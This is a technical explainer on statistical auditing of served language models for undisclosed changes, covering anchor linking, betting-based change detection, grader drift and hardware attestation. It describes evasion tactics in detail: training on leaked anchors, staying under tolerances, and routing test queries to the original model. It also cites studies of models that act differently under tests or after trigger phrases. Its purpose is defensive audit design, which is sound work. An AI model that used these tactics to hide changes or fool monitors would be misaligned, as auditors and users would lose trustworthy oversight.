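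1. A group of reference models answers the first data set, and a program estimates the parameters of each item. Habba and colleagues use a version of the two-parameter model in which each language model has several abilities.
2. The program groups items with similar parameters and picks the most representative item in each group as an anchor.
3. When a new data set arrives, the program estimates the parameters of its items while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. It then picks anchors from the new data set too.
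4. A new model answers only the anchors. The program estimates its abilities from these answers and predicts its scores on the full data sets.

They tested this on results from 395 models on six data sets, and from 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. They added the data sets one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per data set, the predicted scores were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the actual scores on average, and the error did not grow as they added more data sets.

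Anchors had the largest advantage over random items when the test was short. On the six data sets, the predicted and actual rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with 25 anchors per data set and 0.82 with 25 random items. With 100 items, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.91. On MMLU, 100 random items per subject did as well as 100 anchors.

An error of 2 to 3 points is small for a leaderboard but large for a test of whether a model has changed. If the errors are roughly normal, an average error of 2.5 points corresponds to a standard error of about 3. The difference between two independent predictions would then have a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a model's score would have to change by about 12 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some of the error would cancel if the same model answered the same anchors twice, but the provider would have seen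 all the anchors before the second test.

Habba and colleagues also tried using the items with the highest discrimination as anchors, and the predictions became much worse. This seems to conflict with the advice to use highly discriminating anchors, but it probably happened because those items covered only a narrow range of difficulty, while predicting a full score requires anchors of every difficulty.

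### Linking error

The link is an estimate, and its error adds to the error in the served model's score. Suppose the served model answers 400 items on each of two forms and gets about 70% right. If the auditor knew every item's difficulty exactly, the standard error would be 1/√(400 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.11 logits, for each ability and 0.15 for the change between them. If the link also has a standard error of 0.15, the standard error of the change rises to 0.22. An auditor who ignored the link's error and aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate would get 16%. Asking the served model more questions does not fix this, because the link's error stays the same.

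Linking errors also build up along a chain. If an auditor links each month's form only to the one before, and each link has an independent standard error of 0.15 logits, the standard error after 12 links is 0.52 logits. For a model that gets 70% of items right, that is roughly ten percentage points in either direction.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) shows how to carry this error forward. The work comes from Duolingo, whose English test constantly adds new items. A Bayesian calibration produces many plausible sets of item parameters, called draws, instead of a single best estimate. Jewsbury and colleagues calculate a separate link for each of 200 draws and apply it to all the items in that draw. The spread among the 200 links becomes part of the uncertainty in every later estimate.

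Their link is also *robust*, meaning that a few anchors that have changed more than the rest have limited influence on it. Before calculating the final link, they fit a provisional one and remove the worst-fitting 10% of the anchors, repeating this up to five times.

The method was tested on four quarters of data, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. Its estimates of item difficulty had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single calibration of all the data. However, it understated the uncertainty in the item parameters by between 2% and 9% on average.

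An auditor of language models could not use this method directly, because it assumes that different people take the test in each period. In an audit, the same few dozen reference models would probably answer every form. The method would count their peculiarities as new evidence each time, and so understate the uncertainty further.

### How leaked anchors hide a decline

Duolingo's test-takers have no common interest in distorting the scale, but a provider does. Suppose the served model is the only one that takes both forms, so only the anchors connect the forms. Between the two tests, the provider trains the model on the anchors it has logged, which makes them 0.5 logits easier for that model. The model's true accuracy on typical items is 70%, which puts its ability 0.85 logits above their difficulty.

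1. The model gets 79% of the anchors right, because they now seem 0.5 logits easier.
2. The auditor believes that the anchors are as hard as before, and estimates the model's ability at 1.35 instead of 0.85.
3. The model gets 70% of the new items right. A model with an ability of 1.35 should have scored 79%, so the auditor concludes that the new items are 0.5 logits harder than the anchors.

The auditor reports that the model gets 79% of typical items right. If the old model's true score was also 79%, the auditor will not detect the fall to 70%.

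When one model provides the only link between the anchors and the new items, the new items add no evidence about whether that model has changed, because any score on them is consistent with some level of difficulty. A form with 100 anchors and 300 new items is then no more informative about change than the 100 anchors alone. The new items do add evidence if the auditor draws all the items at random from one pool, because the auditor can then assume, without any linking, that the two groups are about equally hard.

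### Rotating anchors and private panels

The provider sees even secret anchors (the items shared between test forms) once they are used in a test. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* recommends chains of different anchors, so that the first form shares some items with the second, and the second shares others with the third. The provider then sees each anchor only once before it is reused to link two forms.

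This helps against slow leaks, such as former candidates sharing questions, but may make things worse if the provider prepares for every item in its logs. In the example above, the auditor overestimated the difficulty of the new items by 0.5 logits. If those items become the next anchors and the provider trains on them too, the next estimate of ability will be a full logit too high, enough to hide a fall from 86% to 70%.

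The auditor can establish the link more safely without the provider, by assembling a panel of open models, storing their weights and running them privately. The panel answers both the old and new items, which gives the new items a difficulty on the old scale before the provider has received any of them. The served model then answers only new items, so the anchors never reach the provider. This extends the single reference model discussed earlier to a group, although selective routing can still defeat this method.

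The panel's models also need strengths and weaknesses across subjects similar to those of the served model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken. If a form contained more coding items than the last one, and the panel had no such strength in coding, Claude would appear to have improved. Keeping each subject's share of the items constant across forms avoids the most obvious cases of this problem.

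If the panel is too weak and every model in it fails an item, the auditor cannot tell whether the item is one logit or four above their ability. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. In a change test, overestimating the difficulty of new items would make the served model look better than it is. Multiple-choice items that are hard for the panel are also less useful, because weak models' scores on them mostly reflect guessing.

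### Checking for drift

Items can become easier or harder over time even if nobody cheats, for example because a fact becomes widely known or a rule changes. Psychometricians call this *item drift*. An auditor can look for it by comparing each anchor's current difficulty with the difficulty recorded earlier.

Robust linking works well if only a few anchors have drifted. Suppose five of 20 anchors have leaked and become two logits easier, while the other 15 are unchanged. The average difficulty has fallen by 0.5 logits, but the median change is zero, so a link based on the median change is unaffected. If all 20 have become 0.5 logits easier, the average and median changes are both 0.5 logits and no anchor stands out. The second case is the greater concern because a provider that keeps logs has all the anchors.

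Measuring each anchor separately for a single model also takes many queries. An auditor would need about 19 answers to one item to estimate its difficulty with a standard error of half a logit, and the provider would learn from so much repetition which items matter.

It is easier to compare the anchors as a group with new items whose difficulty the panel has measured. This is the leak test described earlier, on the logit scale. With 100 anchors and 300 new items, an auditor would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a leak of 0.5 logits at a false-alarm rate of 5%, even if the panel had measured difficulty exactly.

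A stored panel is not enough to detect drift, because the models in it do not change. The auditor also has to add recently released open models from time to time. If many new models from different developers score unusually well on an anchor, the anchor has probably become public or common knowledge. If only the monitored model does, the anchor is more likely to have leaked through the provider's logs.

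Another check, *person-fit*, detects patterns of answers that are improbable for a model of a given ability, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on models they had told to be especially cautious during tests. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only on its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only after a trigger phrase. It flagged 35% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour on every item, because the answers looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

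Leaked anchors could produce a similar pattern, in which the model does better on old items than its performance on new ones would predict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that their experiments do not show whether the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

### Do language models fit the assumptions?

Exam boards calibrate items on hundreds or thousands of people. There are far fewer language models, they answer far more items, and their abilities often cluster because many are versions of one another. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that these differences can make the results of item response theory unreliable. They simulated answers with the characteristics of six benchmarks, across 18,000 combinations of conditions, and tried four estimation methods. The classical methods could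 become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them but sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings, especially if there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. One of the four methods was a pair of linked neural networks, the kind of estimator that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposes for language models.

Experiments with real models give similar results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves at random, used one half to choose the 25 benchmark items with the highest estimated discrimination, and checked those items on the other half. On the AdvBench benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. Habba and colleagues got unstable results with 25 reference models on their six data sets and needed about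 100 for reliable ones, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Federiakin notes that this kind of modelling is generally infeasible with one model.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) gives a more favourable view of IRT, citing a standard textbook for the claim that it tolerates moderate violations of its assumptions. The paper's simulation doesn't test that claim, because it fits the same two-parameter formula that generated the answers. Jiang and colleagues simulated conditions closer to those an auditor would face.

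IRT also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are known, the answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be more problematic for AI benchmarks. The groups of related questions described earlier break the assumption, so the usual formulas understate the error.

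A single ability score may not be enough to describe a model. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an update that made a model more cautious would raise its ability on some benchmarks and lower it on others. An auditor who combined the benchmarks into one scale might see no change.

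These problems are most serious for methods that depend on the parameters of individual items, especially adaptive tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) finds that choosing items adaptively reduces the variance of the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on three benchmarks from about ten adaptive items with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random ones. With 50 items, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive tests also expose their most informative items sooner.

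A change test with several hundred items can use a simpler approach. The auditor needs only the average difficulty of each form, and errors in individual items partly cancel when averaged. If ten panel models take two forms of 400 items each and get about 70% right, the difference in average difficulty has a standard error of about 0.05 logits under the Rasch model. The true standard error will be higher, because related models make the same mistakes. An auditor can estimate how much higher by leaving out one family of models at a time and recalculating the difference.

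### A test for gamed benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used their scale to look for gaming, in which developers tune models to particular benchmarks or report results selectively, without a matching gain in general capability. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty comparable, they used only benchmarks created since 2024, nine optimized-for and ten not. They estimated the models' capabilities from each set separately. To give the two scales a common zero, they included one benchmark in both sets as an anchor, and they repeated the analysis with different anchors.

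Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, averaging 0.22, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

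With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the gaps from random splits were roughly normal, the observed gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the 5% level. The test would still miss a true effect of that size about half the time. The classification makes an effect even harder to detect, because a developer can report a score on a benchmark it didn't tune for, or tune for one and never report the score.

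The test can detect only gaming that helps some models more than others. If tuning helped every model equally on a benchmark, the fitted formula would treat that benchmark as easier and leave the estimated capabilities unchanged. Similarly, if an anchor has leaked, an auditor cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model had an advantage or the items differed in difficulty.

The result is therefore evidence against a large and uneven advantage on the benchmarks that developers advertise. It is much weaker evidence about any one provider, because averaging over many developers' models would dilute the effect of that provider's gaming.

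## When do repeated tests justify declaring a change?

An auditor who monitors a model for a year has to test it many times, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the auditor tests once a week with new items, so that the results are independent, and each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the model never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

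The auditor could divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the 52 tests, leaving about 0.1% for each. To detect a drop from 80% to 70% with 80% power, each test would need about 260 items instead of 110. The auditor would also have to fix the number of tests in advance. Each test would use only that week's data, so weak evidence could not accumulate across weeks.

Someone who keeps pooling all the data and recalculating an ordinary p-value after each new answer is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing has changed, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem for a common monitoring method that compares the most recent scores with a baseline after every observation. The method raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one data set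 and 67% in another.

### Evidence as winnings

*Testing by betting* lets the auditor check the evidence after every answer. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each answer arrives, bets that the model has got worse. The bets must be fair if the model has not changed, so in that case the auditor's wealth cannot grow on average.

Take a model that used to get 80% of items right, and an auditor who suspects that the rate is now 70%. After each right answer the auditor multiplies the wealth by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and after each wrong one by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the rate is still 80%, the average multiplier is

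0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.

If the rate has dropped to 70%, the average multiplier is about 1.06. Starting from 1, the wealth falls to 0.88 after a right answer, rises to 1.31 after a wrong one, falls to 1.15 after another right one and rises to 1.72 after another wrong one.

The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%. *Ville's inequality* guarantees that, if nothing has changed,

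P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine 1,000 auditors testing a model that has not changed. Each starts with one unit, places fair bets, and stops on reaching 20. Fair bets cannot increase their total wealth on average, so it should stay at about 1,000 units or less. At most about 50 of them, or 5%, can therefore be holding 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) gives the same idea for α = 50%, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

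Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an *e-process*, and a test based on one *anytime-valid*, because the false-alarm rate holds no matter when the auditor stops. In the example, the wealth reaches 20 after about 110 items on average if the model's rate has dropped to 70%. An ordinary test with 110 items has only an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and the auditor cannot simply add more items if it fails. With the betting test, the auditor can keep adding items until the wealth reaches 20, although an unlucky run may need several hundred.

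### A betting test for changes in behaviour

The example assumes that the auditor knows the old success rate and is testing for a particular decline. The test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) requires neither assumption. It compares the whole distribution of scores from two models, and a small neural network learns how to bet.

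1. The auditor sends a prompt to the old model and the current one. A scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. Call the two scores b and b′.
2. The network, φ, converts each score into a number between −q and q, where q is below one half. Its training pushes φ up for scores typical of the old model and down for scores typical of the current one.
3. The auditor updates the wealth:

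W_new = W_old × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores as well, and the auditor moves on to the next prompt.

The network has to place each bet using only earlier prompts. If it could train on b and b′ first, it would nearly always win.

The number ε is a tolerance for small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. Ville's inequality then limits false alarms even if the models differ slightly.

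Here is a short run with made-up values.

| Prompt | φ(b) − φ(b′) | Wealth with ε = 0 | Wealth with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 3 | +0.50 | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| 4 | +0.20 | 2.11 | 1.72 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.68 | 1.31 |

If the same pattern continued, the wealth would reach 20 after about 29 prompts with no tolerance and about 55 with a tolerance of 0.05. The tolerance reduces the wealth on every prompt. Even ε = 0.0038, the smallest non-zero value that Richter and colleagues used, divides the wealth by about 4 million over 4,000 prompts, so the network must detect a difference large enough to outweigh that reduction.

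Their first experiment set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three open 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on unsafe answers, saving ten altered versions of each. They scored the models' continuations of prompts from a public toxicity data set. With α = 5% and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 samples, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

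In a second experiment, Llama 3 was trained on five groups of tasks mostly unrelated to toxicity. All five resulting versions became more toxic. At low tolerances, the test detected the change in every version in all 24 runs of 4,000 samples. Detections correctly stopped as the tolerance rose above a version's actual distance from the original.

For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 8B with plain prompts and the same model with a few worked examples in the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, raised the average score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 0.17 to 0.30. The test detected the replacement in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 samples.

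The same rule for choosing the tolerance worked less well with larger models. Worked examples raised the BLEU score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was about eight times as large. Replacing the model with Aya-23-35B raised the score to 0.123, and the test detected no change in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples. That result is correct under the chosen rule, but a user might well care about a change that raises a score by half.

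Richter and colleagues also compared their betting test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch. For two of the three models, the repeated test gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs, compared with 4.2% and 0% for the betting test. Each model had 24 runs, so the repeated test gave false alarms in two runs and the betting test in one or none. Li's results are therefore much stronger evidence of the danger of repeated testing.

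The published procedure sends every prompt to both models, which an auditor cannot do once the old model has been retired. But the test compares distributions of scores, so the two models need not answer the same prompts. An auditor could therefore compare stored scores from one random set of items with new scores from another, provided both sets come from the same pool and each stored score is used once. The provider would never see an item twice, but differences between items would add noise.

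Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not designed to find very narrow changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger. It also cannot detect a change that does not affect the distribution of scores.

### Changes at an unknown date

The tests described so far check whether the current model differs from a fixed baseline. Monitoring is a slightly different problem because the model may stay the same for months and then change.

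A long period without change can make a simple betting test much slower to detect a later change. In the example with multipliers of 0.875 and 1.5, an unchanged model typically reduces the wealth to less than a hundred-billionth of a unit over 1,000 items. If the rate then drops to 70%, the auditor needs about 1,000 more items to bring the wealth back up to 20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bettor before every item. Each new bettor brings one unit, and the auditor tracks the total wealth M of all of them:

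M_new = L × (M_old + 1),

where L is the multiplier for the latest answer. Bettors who started long before the change may have lost almost everything, but those who started around the time of the change have not. This is a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. A related method, CUSUM, tracks only the most successful bettor, replacing (M_old + 1) with the larger of M_old and 1. With the same threshold, CUSUM never raises the alarm earlier, so Shin and colleagues recommend the total when the auditor cannot calibrate a separate threshold for each method.

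This kind of monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, so it guarantees a minimum *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm. If nothing changes, the bettors have brought in n units after n items, and their total averages n because the bets are fair. The total therefore takes, on average, at least 10,400 items to reach 10,400, which is a year of testing at 200 items a week.

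If false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate, and the average run length (the mean time until a false alarm) is one year, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an average run length of nearly 20 years.

The *detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm. In the example, with a threshold of 10,400, a drop to 70% takes roughly 190 items to detect, or about a week. Because wealth grows by multiplication, raising the threshold enough to make false alarms 20 times rarer adds only about 106 items to the delay.

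An auditor can also limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, by giving later bettors less and less money so that the total never exceeds one unit. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also describes longer delays as a frequent result of this stricter guarantee. For routine monitoring, occasional false alarms that the auditor can check privately are probably preferable to longer delays.

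### What an adaptive provider does to the guarantees

A provider that watches the audit can choose when to change its model, but this does not affect the false-alarm guarantee. Shin and colleagues explicitly allow an adversary who sees all the earlier data before deciding when to make the change and what to change to. Their bound on the average run length needs no assumption about either decision.

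The guarantee depends on how the auditor chooses items. Suppose an unchanged model gets 80% right overall but only 50% on hard items, and the auditor starts picking hard items after a few wrong answers. The average multiplier on those items is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.19, so the wealth will typically reach 20 after about two dozen of them. Drawing every item at random from the whole pool avoids this. An auditor who wants to focus on one subject can use the baseline rate for that subject.

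Zhou and colleagues give the auditor much more freedom by testing a different claim, that the model reaches a minimum score on *every* sufficiently large group of inputs. If that is true, no choice of group gives the auditor a winning bet. The auditor can therefore choose groups on a hunch and stop at any time, and some of the paper's experiments reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. But a pass shows only that this auditor's search did not detect a failure. It would certify the model as good on all groups only if the search were guaranteed to find any failure that existed.

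Power and detection delay have no such protection. Shin and colleagues' analysis of the delay generally assumes that observations after the change come from the changed model and do not depend on earlier observations. Selective routing breaks this assumption. If the provider sends every test query to the original model, the auditor's wealth never grows on average.

An auditor who bets on a larger change can also miss random mixing. In the earlier 20% substitution example, the overall rate falls only to 78%. With multipliers of 0.875 and 1.5, wealth tends to shrink unless the rate is below about 75%, so this auditor would probably never detect the mixture. An auditor who expects 78% would use multipliers of 0.975 and 1.1 and would need about as many items as the ordinary test in that example.

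The auditor does not have to guess the size of the change. Shin and colleagues show that an average of several valid monitors is still valid, so the auditor can divide the money among bettors who expect different declines. With four bettors, each starts with a quarter of the money, so the one with the right expectation has to grow its share four times as much. For a drop to 70%, this adds at most about 50 items to the test.

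The auditor should keep the running wealth private, because a provider that knew the wealth was close to the threshold could serve the original model until it fell.

### Setting a tolerance from quiet periods

A test with no tolerance will eventually detect any difference in the scores, including harmless ones such as the variation between servers described earlier. If the auditor doesn't set the temperature or the maximum answer length, a change to the provider's defaults can look like a new model.

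The auditor can estimate how large such differences are from periods when the model is known not to have changed. Running stored open weights on several kinds of hardware gives the cleanest data. For a closed model, the auditor must rely on sessions close together in time or on the provider's word that a dated version is fixed. These sessions should cover different hours and days and use the same settings and grader as the real tests.

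The betting test already allows for the variation between sessions that comes from the choice of items, so the auditor should subtract it. Suppose the average scores of many 400-item sessions have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. For a model that gets 80% right, chance in the items and answers accounts for 2 points. Servers, load and similar causes account for the rest, which is √(2.5² − 2²) = 1.5 points. If these effects follow a normal distribution, they lower the score by more than 2.5 points in only about 5% of sessions, so the auditor could test whether the rate is below 77.5% instead of 80%. Detecting a drop to 70% would then take about 210 items instead of 110.

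A simpler check uses ranks. Van Meer and Koning observe that, if nothing has changed, a new result is equally likely to fall in any position among the stored ones, so after 19 quiet sessions the next has a one in 20 chance of being the lowest. They turn such ranks into an anytime-valid test that needs no assumption about the shape of the noise but does require that the order of the sessions carries no information. That requirement would fail if, for example, the quiet sessions all took place at night and the later ones in busy hours.

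Richter and colleagues' smallest non-zero tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and itself at different settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. Their distance estimates tended to rise as the network producing them trained on more data, so an auditor should estimate the tolerance with about as many samples as the test will use.

A provider that knows the tolerance can also keep each change small enough to stay within it. If the auditor allows 2.5 points and resets the baseline every month, a provider could lower the score by two points a month without triggering an alarm, so the auditor should keep the original baseline. The tolerance will also be too wide if the provider was already mixing in a substitute from time to time during the supposedly quiet period used to set it.

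### Graders that change

Many auditors use a language model to grade open-ended answers, and that grader can change too. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. A grader can therefore be very consistent across repeated runs and still give quite different scores after an update.

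The average score may not reveal a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models as graders of research proposals and found that newer versions were not reliably harsher. With Mistral-Small, 93% of the scores were the same value, yet 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed between versions.

The easiest way to prevent changes in the grader is to use an open-weight model and store its weights. An auditor who needs a commercial grader can keep the audited model's old answers and have the current grader score old and new answers together, in random order. If the grader has become harsher, it will be harsher on both. This doubles the cost of grading but requires no extra queries to the audited provider.

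When regrading everything is too expensive, rescoring a small fixed set of answers can reveal a change in the grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an update to an essay grader shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays on a schedule caught four of the five shifts in the study.

Li's method does this continuously. The auditor sets aside answers that people have graded and regularly has the current grader rescore one. Li calls these answers anchors, but unlike anchor items, they go to the audited provider only if it also supplies the grader. One betting process tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores, and another tracks the model being monitored. If the grader's alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the model's alarm, the auditor attributes the change to the grader.

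Li tested this with 200 human-graded answers, rescoring one after every five items. When the grader received stricter instructions, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in every run on the other. In these runs, the method allowed the grader's alarm to be up to 300 items late. With only 50 human-graded answers, one rescored after every 20 items, and an allowance of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grader to the monitored model in most runs. The grader's process has to collect evidence quickly enough to keep up with the main one.

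An auditor can also combine a cheap grader with occasional expert checks. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, use the cheap grade for every answer and check each one with probability π. The multiplier becomes

e(cheap) + [e(expert) − e(cheap)] × (1/π if checked, 0 if not).

Suppose the cheap grader marks a right answer wrong, and π is one half. Without a check, the multiplier is 1.5. With a check, it is 1.5 + (0.875 − 1.5) × 2 = 0.25. The average of the two is 0.875, the correct multiplier for a right answer, so the cheap grader's mistakes do not raise the false-alarm rate. With these bets, the auditor must check at least 42% of answers to keep the wealth from becoming negative. Smaller bets allow fewer checks but gain evidence more slowly.

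### After the alarm

An alarm shows that there is enough evidence of a change, but not when the change happened. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, criticises monitoring methods that confuse the date of the alarm with the date of the change. If a small decline begins in March and the alarm comes in June, the auditor should not tell users that the results from April and May are safe.

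The results that caused the alarm also tend to exaggerate the change. In the running example, an alarm after exactly 50 items requires at least 18 wrong answers, so the score will be 64% or less even if the model's true rate is 70%.

The auditor should therefore confirm the change with a new form that played no part in the alarm. About 170 new items give an 80% chance of confirming a drop from 80% to 70%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the monitor raises one false alarm a year on average, and the errors of the two steps are independent, a false accusation would occur about once a century. If a new server or a changed grader caused the alarm, the new form will probably show the same false decline, so the auditor should check the grader and run a reference model before using it.

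An alarm may be correct even if the second test does not confirm it, because the fault may have been temporary or the provider may have noticed the tests and restored the original model. Running the second form of the test at a random time and from another account makes a deliberate restoration less likely.

Once the change is confirmed, the old baseline describes a model the provider no longer serves. Testing against it would keep raising alarms for the same change and could hide a further one. The auditor should keep the old results as a record of the original model, measure the changed model on another new form, and restart the wealth at one unit. The items that led to the alarm are a poor choice for the new baseline because they are already exposed, and a public alarm would give the provider a good reason to search its logs for them.

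## What can no choice of questions establish?

Every design so far needs at least some test queries to reach the model that ordinary users get. If a provider can separate every test query from ordinary use and answer it with the original model, no choice of questions will reveal the substitution. The argument has four steps:

1. The auditor sends a query, chosen in any way at all. The original model answers it whether or not the provider is honest, so the answer has the same distribution in both cases.
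2. The auditor chooses the next query, perhaps using the earlier answers and fresh random numbers. The history has the same distribution in both cases, so the next query and its answer do too.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later query, so the complete record of the audit has the same distribution in both cases.
4. A statistical test is a rule that turns this record into an alarm or no alarm. It therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases, and its power equals its false-alarm rate.

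This limit holds for any number of items, any schedule and any statistic. Log probabilities don't help, because the original model produces those too. *Red-team* evaluations, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, have the same limit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that such evaluations cannot verify that the served model is the expected *checkpoint*, or saved version of the weights.

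A provider can come close to this without perfect separation. Suppose each test query has a probability ε of slipping through to the substitute. The chance that any of n queries slips through is at most nε, and if none does, the record is the same as under honesty. With a false-alarm rate of α,

power ≤ α + nε.

If a filter misses one test query in 10,000, an audit of 400 queries with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most 9% power. This limit applies to every statistic, including those that can identify a substitute from a single answer, whereas the dilution rule applied only to averages.

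The argument assumes that the auditor sees only the answers to their own queries. Evidence about the provider's computers, or about the answers other people receive, could distinguish the two cases, but obtaining it usually requires the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews three systems for verifying what a provider serves or bills for, and all three need the provider's cooperation.

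### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected region of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. *Remote attestation* lets an outsider check what is running there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the code and data as they load. For a language model, the data can include the weights.
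2. The processor signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
4. The report also contains a fresh random number and the key that encrypts the connection, so nobody can reuse an old report or one from another session.

An auditor could detect changes without asking any test questions by comparing hashes of the model's weights. If the hash is the same as last month's, the weights are the same. This works for closed models too, because a hash does not reveal the weights.

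Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, it reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. The slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many chips. Only certain Nvidia chips support this kind of protection, so providers that use Google's or Amazon's chips would have to redesign their systems.

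With attestation, the user has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's account of what it runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* also stresses that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. The expected hash is informative only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. Otherwise the attested program could contain both models and a rule that sends suspected tests to the original.

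Selective routing can also happen outside the protected region. Each attestation report covers one session, so a provider could send the auditor to an attested server and everyone else to an unattested one. To prevent this, users' software must also check the report for its own session and refuse to connect if the check fails.

### Checking answers after the fact

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a way to check answers that a provider has already given. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Many systems then add random noise to the scores and choose the token with the highest total,

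ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which a program generates from a seed. A verifier who has the weights and knows the seed can recompute the totals and see which token should have appeared.

Suppose T is 1, token A has a score of 2.0 and noise of −0.3, and token B has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 1.7 and 2.4, so the answer should contain B. If it contains A, the verifier records a gap of 0.7. Small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a token even when the provider is honest, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

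In experiments on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that part of the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits. The standard version of the test could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for the largest model when honest answers came from several kinds of hardware.

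Because the check happens afterwards, an auditor can apply it to answers that other people received. Volunteers could hand over recent conversations with the seeds and settings used. The volunteers sent these as ordinary requests, so the provider had no test queries to single out. The auditor has to trust the volunteers' records and its own copy of the model, but not the provider.

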